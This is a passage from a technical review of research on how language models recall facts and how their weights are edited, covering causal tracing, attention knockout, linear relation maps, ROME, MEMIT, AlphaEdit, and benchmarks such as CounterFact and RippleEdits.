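Restoring the component recovers 0.04 of the 0.79 in probability that "Paris" lost, or 5%. It recovers 1.90 of the 8.76 lost in logit difference, or 22%. Measuring by probability therefore gives a low score to a component that moves the model part of the way towards the right answer. It can also miss components that work against the right answer, since a probability of 0.01 can barely fall further.

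In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token appears more important when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With swapped subjects, the MLP effects at that token were 4.33 times as large as those at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratio fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens together mattered more than the last one by logit difference.

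Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects where possible, measuring the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows of layers. Their results weaken the claim that MLP recall is sharply concentrated at one token and a few layers. The results bear less on the early site in the hidden states, because their experiments on facts restored only MLP outputs.

### Three steps from subject to answer

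Another way to study recall is to leave the prompt intact and block information from moving inside the model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) does this with attention knockout, which prevents one token from attending to another in chosen layers. Researchers use causal tracing to find states that contain useful information, whereas knockout shows when that information moves.

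The researchers tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had completed correctly. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

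To see what the subject's hidden state contains by then, Geva and colleagues converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as if it were the model's final state. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, not counting common words. Switching off ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. These results support a central role for MLP layers but place much of their contribution before the middle layers that Meng and colleagues emphasised.

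The account of attention differs more. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the right answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last token. In the subject's hidden state, however, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects the property needed to complete the prompt rather than just copying the most prominent one.

Some of the knowledge may also be in the attention weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map a token of the subject's name to the answer. The analysis is approximate because it applies the weights to raw token embeddings rather than the hidden states that the head normally receives. Still, facts are probably not stored only in the MLP layers.

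### Relations that a linear map can decode

If the subject's hidden state contains many properties, the model needs a way to extract the right one. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single linear map approximates this step well. Bau co-authored the paper, a collaboration between MIT, Northeastern, the Technion and Harvard.

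Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and $F(s)$ the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", the researchers approximate

$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the average Jacobian of $F$, which records how much each number in the output changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. The vector $b$ is the average of $F(s) - Ws$. Eight examples of a relation are enough to estimate both. $W$ tends to underestimate the size of changes, and the constant $\beta$, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this.

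Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, language and social bias. They counted how often the map predicted the same first token as GPT-J for new subjects. For almost half of the relations, the two agreed in more than 60% of cases.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the model uses the information that the map reads. The researchers therefore inverted the map to calculate how the subject's state would have to change to produce another answer, $o'$, in place of $o$:

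$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $W = \text{diag}(2, 4)$, and let "trumpet" correspond to $o = (2, 4)$ and "guitar" to $o' = (6, 4)$. The change is then $\Delta s = (2, 0)$. Adding it to the state for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". A real $W$ is hard to invert reliably, so the researchers keep only its strongest directions. For almost all relations, such edits changed the model's answer more often than the map predicted it correctly.

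The approximation fails for other relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. Results tended to be worst for relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) returns to which relations a linear map can decode.

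The maps also work as a diagnostic tool called the attribute lens, which applies a relation's map to a hidden state to show the predicted answer. The researchers gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked about the same fact. GPT-J's top answer was correct in 2% of cases, while the lens's top answer was correct in 54%, and its top three included the correct answer in 71%. In Bau's terms, the model often still knew the correct answer but did not use it.

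### Mamba and other model families

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tests whether the results of causal tracing hold beyond transformers. It repeats several of these experiments on Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model without attention heads or MLP layers, and compares it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. In each Mamba block, one path brings in information from earlier tokens and another, the gate, controls how much passes through. A final matrix, $W_o$, converts the result into a vector that is added to the hidden state.

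They corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, as Zhang and Nanda advised, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about sport. Across 400 facts, Mamba had an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the end of the prompt. In Pythia, the MLP outputs had an effect at the early site but not at the late one. The early site therefore does not depend on noise, although they still measured probability and restored the outputs of ten layers at a time.

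Mamba's components had less distinct roles. The path from earlier tokens mattered mainly at the late site, much as attention does in a transformer, but no component had a strong effect at the early site alone. In the path-blocking test, $W_o$ was the most important component at both sites. The division between layers was sharper. Up to layer 46, restoring a hidden state had a strong effect only at the last subject token. After that layer, restoring the state at the end of the prompt recovered the whole answer.

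The linear maps matched more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Attention knockout was harder to adapt to Mamba, because it mixes information from earlier tokens in a way that makes a single token's contribution difficult to remove. The researchers could block what a token passed to all later tokens, but not what it passed to the last token alone.

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site results from reading text in order. A model can first recognise the whole subject at the end of its name, and information about the subject becomes useful from there on. This would explain why two such different architectures behave alike. It also fits the exceptions where a single early word already identifies the company, but comparing two models cannot establish it.

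All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) adapts the tests of Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues to a wider range of transformers, using 100 correctly completed prompts. It focuses on the last subject token. This lets it compare how different models use that position, but it could miss recall that begins earlier in the name, as with "Windows Media Player".

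## Writing a new fact into a model's weights

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes one fact into a language model by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer. If their account of recall is right, changing a middle MLP layer's output for "Eiffel Tower" should change the location the model gives for the tower, however the question is worded. MEMIT followed later that year and writes thousands of facts at once.

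### One edit with ROME

Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 XL to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". To make this edit, ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as an associative memory that maps keys to values, as Bau and colleagues had done with a layer of an image generator. The key is the input to $W$, a vector of 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The value is the output, a vector of 1,600 numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state.

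The researcher first chooses a layer. Meng and colleagues use layer 18, near the peak of the MLP effect in their causal traces. The matrix they edit has about ten million weights, less than 1% of the model.

The key should represent the Eiffel Tower in any context, but the activations at the end of the name also depend on the words before it. The researchers therefore put short random texts $x_j$, generated by the model itself, in front of the subject $s$ and average the keys at the subject's last token:

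$$k_* = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Their settings list 20 such texts, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1 on the benchmark described below, but using more or longer texts made almost no difference.

The words "is in the city of" come after the name, so the key contains no information about them. The value therefore has to supply the new location along with whatever else the layer normally contributes about the tower. To find it, ROME runs the model with the layer's output at the last subject token replaced by a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

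$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P$ gives the original model's predictions, $P_z$ gives its predictions with $z$ in place, $o_*$ is "Rome" and $p$ is the prompt about the city. The first term is small when "Rome" is likely after each of the random texts, which helps the edit hold in different contexts. The second term limits changes to the model's predictions about what the subject is. It compares the predictions with and without $z$ on a different prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The constant $\gamma$ sets this term's weight.

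In an invented example, the original model continues $p'$ with "tower" with probability 0.9 and "city" with probability 0.1. If a trial vector makes the two equally likely, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The search would then favour a vector that still describes a tower. But the penalty covers only this one prompt, so the objective doesn't directly protect the architect's name or the tower's height. The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires a typical probability of at least 95% for "Rome".

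ROME also needs the matrix $C$, which describes the keys that the layer already uses. Nobody has a list of the facts in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected while the model processes Wikipedia articles. These keys come from every kind of token, not just names. A sample is enough because multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

The last step applies the rank-one update from the work on image generators. It turns $W$ into a matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$, the vector the search found, for the key $k_*$. The formula is exact here because the matrix produces the MLP's output directly. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

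The formula also predicts which other subjects the edit will affect. For any other key $k'$, the layer's output changes by

$$(W' - W)k' = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k'}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0.3 for the Louvre, the Louvre receives 30% of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower. The model is therefore most likely to wrongly place a subject in Rome when its key is similar to the Eiffel Tower's.

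After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that the Eiffel Tower "is right across from St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". For comparison, Meng and colleagues trained the attention weights of layer 33, in the region of the late site, to produce the same answer. That model also put the tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but called it a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower was. Training the attention weights had taught the model to produce a word after a particular sentence, whereas ROME had changed something the model used in several sentences.

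### CounterFact and its measures

A successful edit should raise the probability of "Rome", but that alone is a weak test. If the probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the model will still answer "Paris". The model may also have learned only the exact sentence used for the edit, or it may answer "Rome" to every question about a city.

Existing benchmarks missed some of these failures. One of them, zsRE, consists of questions with short factual answers and tests for side effects with a randomly chosen unrelated question. On GPT-2 XL, seven editing methods scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on the unrelated questions, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, even though some of them severely damaged related facts.

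Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that models usually consider less likely than the truth. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Besides the statement to insert, it contains two paraphrases, ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and openings for longer texts, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". The benchmark has five main measures:

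- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the true one, given the original prompt.
- Paraphrase success applies the same test to rewordings. Some of these begin with an unrelated sentence.
- Neighbourhood success is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the true answer remains more likely than the new one.
- Fluency measures the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in generated text, and falls when the model repeats itself.
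- Consistency compares the vocabulary of generated text with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. For the Eiffel Tower edit, these would be articles about things in Rome.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first three scores, so it is low if any one of them is low. For example, a method with 99.9% efficacy, 95.8% paraphrase success and 6.9% neighbourhood success has an ordinary average of 67.5 but an overall score of only 18.1.

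The three success rates compare the probabilities of only two answers, so an edit counts as effective even if "Rome" has a probability of 2%, "Paris" 1% and some other city 50%. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the two probabilities. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the gap was 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts but 62.7 on paraphrases, so the model preferred the new fact much less strongly in other wordings than the 96.4% success rate on paraphrases suggests.

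### ROME against earlier methods

The researchers compared the methods on GPT-2 XL using 7,500 records, inserting one fact at a time. Fine-tuning trained the MLP weights of one layer on the new statement, and a constrained version limited how far any weight could move. Knowledge Neurons changed a few selected neurons. KE and MEND each use a second network, called a hypernetwork, that learns to predict a suitable weight change. The researchers tested both as originally trained and again after training them on CounterFact.

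| Method on GPT-2 XL | Score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 35.6 | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 586.6 | 31.2 |
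| KE, trained on CounterFact | 18.1 | 99.9% | 95.8% | 6.9% | 383.0 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 14.9 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% | 570.0 | 33.2 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 621.9 | 41.9 |

Most of the methods could insert the statement itself, but only ROME also did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. Ordinary fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but changed the answers for many neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning left most neighbours' answers unchanged but failed on half of the paraphrases. The unedited model's neighbourhood success was 78.1%, and ROME's was less than three points lower.

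The same pattern held for GPT-J on 2,000 records. ROME scored 91.5 overall, compared with 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning and 63.2 for MEND. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 100% efficacy but only 10.3% neighbourhood success.

The researchers also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts written after 50 of the edits. The volunteers chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from constrained fine-tuning. However, they tended to find ROME's text less fluent, a loss the automatic measure had not detected.

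Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at different layers and tokens to test whether location mattered. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject, and its success on paraphrased prompts peaked around layer 18. These results agree with the average causal traces and support the idea that the middle MLP layers contribute to recall. They are weaker evidence that a fact is stored in one particular layer, since Meng and colleagues themselves hypothesized that any of several middle layers could store it.

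### Solving for many facts at once

Practical uses, such as updating a model after an election, may require hundreds or thousands of edits. Applying ROME repeatedly doesn't work at that scale. On GPT-J, it did well for up to ten edits but was already deteriorating at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022; ICLR 2023) introduced MEMIT, which solves for all the new facts together and divides the change among several layers.

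Within one layer, let the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$ be the existing keys and values, and those of $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT minimises the total error on both:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K_0 - M_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert W'K_1 - M_1 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W'K_0 - M_0)K_0^T + (W'K_1 - M_1)K_1^T = 0$$

As in ROME, the derivation assumes that training has already minimised the error on the old pairs, so $(WK_0 - M_0)K_0^T = 0$. Writing the new matrix as $W' = W + \Delta$ therefore reduces the first term to $\Delta K_0K_0^T$, and the unknown old values drop out. With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$ and $R = M_1 - WK_1$, the part of the new values that the layer does not yet produce, the solution is

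$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

This has the same form as UCE's formula for image generators, and neither requires the layer to return the new values exactly.

The scale of $C_0$ now matters. Meng and colleagues estimate the average of $kk^T$ from sample text and multiply it by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. This gives the old knowledge the weight of 15,000 average keys, against one for each new fact. For a single new fact with key $k$, the layer makes up a fraction

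$$\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = k^T C_0^{-1} k$$

of the missing value. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $q$ was 1.25, so the update covered 56% of the gap. Doubling $\lambda$ would halve $q$ and reduce the figure to 38%. In tests on GPT-J, a larger $\lambda$ protected neighbours and fluency but weakened the new facts, and the overall score was highest at around 10,000.

### Spreading the change over layers

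Causal tracing on 501 facts suggested that MLP layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J work together in recall, so MEMIT edits all six. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each fact, search for a vector $z_i$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8. The search uses the first term of ROME's objective and limits the length of the change to three quarters of the original hidden state's length.
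2. At layer 3, compute the key for every fact and ask the layer to contribute one sixth of the difference between $z_i$ and the current hidden state after layer 8.
3. Apply the closed-form update to the layer's second matrix.
4. Run the model again, because the edit has changed the inputs of all later layers, and measure how much of each difference remains.
5. Repeat the process at layer 4 with one fifth of the remainder, at layer 5 with one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 takes all that is left.

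For example, suppose one number in a hidden state has to rise by 6, and the change is spread over six layers. The edit to layer 3 is meant to add 1. If the number rises by only 0.7, the remaining 5.3 is divided among the five layers left, so the edit to layer 4 is meant to add 5.3/5 = 1.06. Later layers can thus make up part of an earlier shortfall. The change can be divided this way because each MLP layer adds its output to the same running total.

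Editing more layers improved efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbourhood success together. Edits to late MLP layers or to attention did considerably worse.

### Results at 10,000 edits

The largest test inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX.

| Model and method | Score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
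| GPT-J, no edit | 22.4 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.1 | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-J, repeated ROME | 50.3 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 23.7 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 606.4 | 36.9 |

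Repeated ROME scored about 50% on all three success rates, as a random choice between the two answers would. Together with a consistency of 3.3, this suggests that the edits had wrecked the model. Fine-tuning inserted the statements but made the model's text highly repetitive. MEND hardly changed the model, so its high neighbourhood score means little.

MEMIT performed far better, although its neighbourhood success on GPT-J was almost ten points below the unedited model's. With few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases and slightly worse on neighbours. Meng and colleagues attribute ROME's advantage on paraphrases to its exact constraint.

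MEMIT also inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. Here the right answer has to be the model's top prediction, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than one alternative. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 96.7% on the original questions and from 25.8% to 89.7% on paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 27%. Applying ROME repeatedly gave only 21.0% accuracy on the original questions and reduced accuracy on the unrelated ones to 0.9%.

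In two smaller demonstrations, the researchers added the November 2022 US election results to GPT-J and improved its knowledge of astronomy. The election edits succeeded on all the original prompts and 94% of the paraphrases. The model's accuracy in naming the constellations of 289 stars rose from 53% to 86%.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. Every method tested had difficulty changing an athlete's sport. Mixing two kinds of fact in one batch caused no additional difficulty, as performance was close to the average for the two kinds edited separately.

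MEMIT took about 7.4 hours to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. Repeated ROME took 12.3 hours, fine-tuning took 29 minutes, and MEND took 98 seconds, not counting the time to train MEND's hypernetwork. Most of MEMIT's time went into finding the vectors $z_i$ one after another, but several processors could find them in parallel.

### AlphaEdit and other successors

Researchers now use ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023) mainly as baselines for newer methods. A prominent successor is *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025. MEMIT penalises changes to old outputs, whereas AlphaEdit allows weight changes only in directions along which the old keys have almost no component.

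To find these directions, Fang and colleagues decompose $K_0K_0^T$ into eigenvectors, perpendicular directions whose eigenvalues show how strongly the old keys use them. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and build a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector. For a single batch of facts, *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

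$$\Delta = R K_1^T P\,(K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

This formula replaces MEMIT's penalty $C_0$ with the projection $P$ and adds the identity matrix $I$ to keep the change small. When earlier batches of edits also need protection, the formula includes the term $K_pK_p^TP$ inside the brackets, where $K_p$ contains the keys from those edits.

In a small example, suppose all old keys lie along $(1, 0)$, so $P = \text{diag}(0, 1)$. The new key is $(1, 1)$, and its output should change by $(2, 0)$. The formula gives

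$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old key's output does not change, while the new key's output moves by $(1, 0)$, half the intended amount. In a real model the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the protection is approximate. It also depends on how well the sampled keys represent the knowledge stored in the model.

Fang and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 CounterFact edits, applied in 20 batches of 100.

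| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Neighbourhood, no edit | Neighbourhood, MEMIT | Neighbourhood, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-J | 98.6% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 65.7% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did better throughout, with the largest gain in efficacy on Llama 3. But neighbourhood success on that model fell by more than 21 points, so projecting the update did not prevent side effects on related facts.

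*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares its method with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET and PRUNE. EMMET extends ROME's exact constraint to whole batches of edits, and PRUNE aims to preserve a model's general abilities as edits accumulate. In *ALOE* (2026), AlphaEdit was the strongest of five established editors, but its results varied between model families. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on two Llama models after many successive edits.

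These successors change which directions an edit may use or how it balances old and new facts. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), these methods still assume that the model reads the subject first and predicts the answer to its right. Diffusion language models can fill in text in other orders, so the assumption may not hold for them.

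## Checking what a fact edit has changed

CounterFact tests whether an edited model still prefers the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and whether its answers about neighbouring subjects stay the same. Later studies ran harder tests of the same methods, examining whether causal tracing had picked the right layer, whether related facts changed along with the edited one, how many edits a model could take, and whether it would write the new answer when generating text freely.

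### Whether tracing picks the right layer

ROME's default layer comes from causal traces averaged over many facts, but the trace of a single fact can peak at a different layer. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a given layer should work best for the facts whose traces are strong there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

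For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. They then applied ROME at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their rewrite score compares the new answer's gain in probability with the largest gain possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

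If the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, the score is 0.88/0.98 ≈ 0.90.

At layer 6 the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for facts with stronger traces. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

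Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from its failure at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. Many facts also had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, such as in layers 16 to 20, and ROME could still change them at layer 6.

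Perhaps inserting a false answer is simply the wrong task for comparison with tracing. The researchers therefore tried four variants:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it produced when noise hid the subject.
- Fact erasure makes the correct answer less likely.
- Fact amplification makes the correct answer more likely.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject.

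They ran these with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The clearest positive relationship appeared when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, which has the same noisy input as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose one.

Meng and colleagues rely instead on whether an edit generalizes. On ROME's project page, they distinguish knowing a fact from repeating it by rote, because knowledge carries over to other contexts. By that standard, an edit that holds across many wordings has changed what the model knows. This argument doesn't require the trace of a fact to predict the best layer for editing it, and neither does their conjecture that any of several middle layers could store a fact.

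Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same hidden state, an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. They still find this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

Their result shows that a fact's own trace does not indicate where to edit it, and that a successful edit at some layer is not evidence that the layer originally held the fact. It does not refute the tracing results, which concern where the model carries information while it processes a prompt. It also does not refute the finding that ROME works best, on average, at the last token of the subject, although nobody in these studies checked that choice of token fact by fact.

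### Whether the consequences of a fact follow

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy. The tower's time zone should stay the same, because Paris and Rome share one, but it should change if the edit moves the tower to London. A good test therefore has to identify which facts depend on the edited one, and CounterFact doesn't do this.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark for these dependent facts, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They took three groups of facts from the knowledge base Wikidata: 2,000 recently added, 1,000 random and 1,000 about popular subjects. They then used handwritten rules for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The questions fall under six criteria, which the table illustrates with the tower where possible. The scores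 are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups.

| Criterion | Example | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower is now in Italy | 26.5% |
| Composition with the new answer | The mayor of the tower's city is now the mayor of Rome | 37.9% |
| Composition through another subject | The city of Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower is now Rome | 37.7% |
| Other names for the subject | "La tour Eiffel" is also in Rome | At least 86.8% |
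| Preservation of other answers | A musician who gains a sibling keeps the existing ones | – |
| Other relations of the subject | The tower keeps its height | 37.6% |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose original answers the model knew. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% over the six criteria, depending on the model and the group of facts. Facts about popular subjects, which usually have more dependent facts, were especially difficult. On logical generalisation in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular ones.

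One plausible reason is that the model has learned "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate fact and does not derive it from the city. ROME's objective has no term for the country, so the old country could survive the edit. But this would explain only some of the failures. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME, the model had kept the old answer in 20.5% of cases. In the others, the edit had disturbed the related fact without updating it, and the model either avoided answering, with words such as "unknown" (45% of the total), or produced a wrong name or unrelated text.

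The researchers also left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. The comparison favours the prompt in one respect, because the researchers always supplied the relevant fact, whereas a deployed system would have to find it. They also tested the two methods on somewhat different questions, because the selection depended on which edits had succeeded. Still, LLaMA could work out many of the consequences from the prompt with its weights unchanged, so a lack of reasoning ability cannot be the whole problem.

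### Whether the model survives repeated edits

In 2024 several groups reported that a single ROME edit could wreck a model. After such a "disabling edit", the model might repeat one word endlessly, fail at other tasks and lose earlier edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the problem to a mismatch between ROME's formula and its published code.

The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code used it in some places and the key from the prompt alone, $k_o$, in others:

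$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

The mistake hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but when they differ, the denominator can come close to zero. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $k_o = (0.01, 1)$, the denominator is 0.01. It would be 1 with $k_*$ in both places, so the update is roughly 100 times too large.

Gupta and colleagues compared the original code with a corrected version on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

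| Test | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, each edit on a fresh model | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Overall score after 5,000 edits in a row | 57.5 | 80.2 |
| Efficacy after 5,000 edits | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Paraphrase success after 5,000 edits | 59.1% | 96.2% |
| Neighbourhood success after 5,000 edits | 52.1% | 59.5% |

The correction removed the sudden collapse but not the gradual damage. With the corrected code, neighbourhood success was 80.6% when every edit started from a fresh model and about 21 points lower after the long sequence of edits. The fault may also have contributed to repeated ROME's poor results in the original comparison with MEMIT.

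Some facts remained hard to edit even without the fault. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes the collapses to mismatched keys, and examines the facts whose edits had caused them. With consistent keys, these edits no longer broke the model, but they often failed to take effect because a test prompt that begins with the subject produces a very different key. Adding random text before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but success on paraphrases was still only 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J.

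AlphaEdit, which limits updates to directions in which the old keys have almost no component, continues to work through more edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its main success rates after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000, compared with 3,000 in the original tests.

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
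| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

An efficacy of 50% is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the available directions. That doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered, and they leave open whether the recovery is a measurement error. The drop may also be a measurement error, since four different models fell to almost the same value at the same point.

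Their other tests give clearer evidence of damage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3's score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by the end. They also could not reproduce AlphaEdit's figures for generated text. Replacing a faulty text-generation function brought the unedited models' results closer to the published figures, but the edited models still produced incoherent text.

AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model's architecture. It achieved 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B, with a loss of four points on neighbours, but 45.3% efficacy on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so the edit may not change the hidden state by the amount the formula calculates. Efficacy on Phi-3 was 48.9%, but the model had preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases before any edit, so this result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

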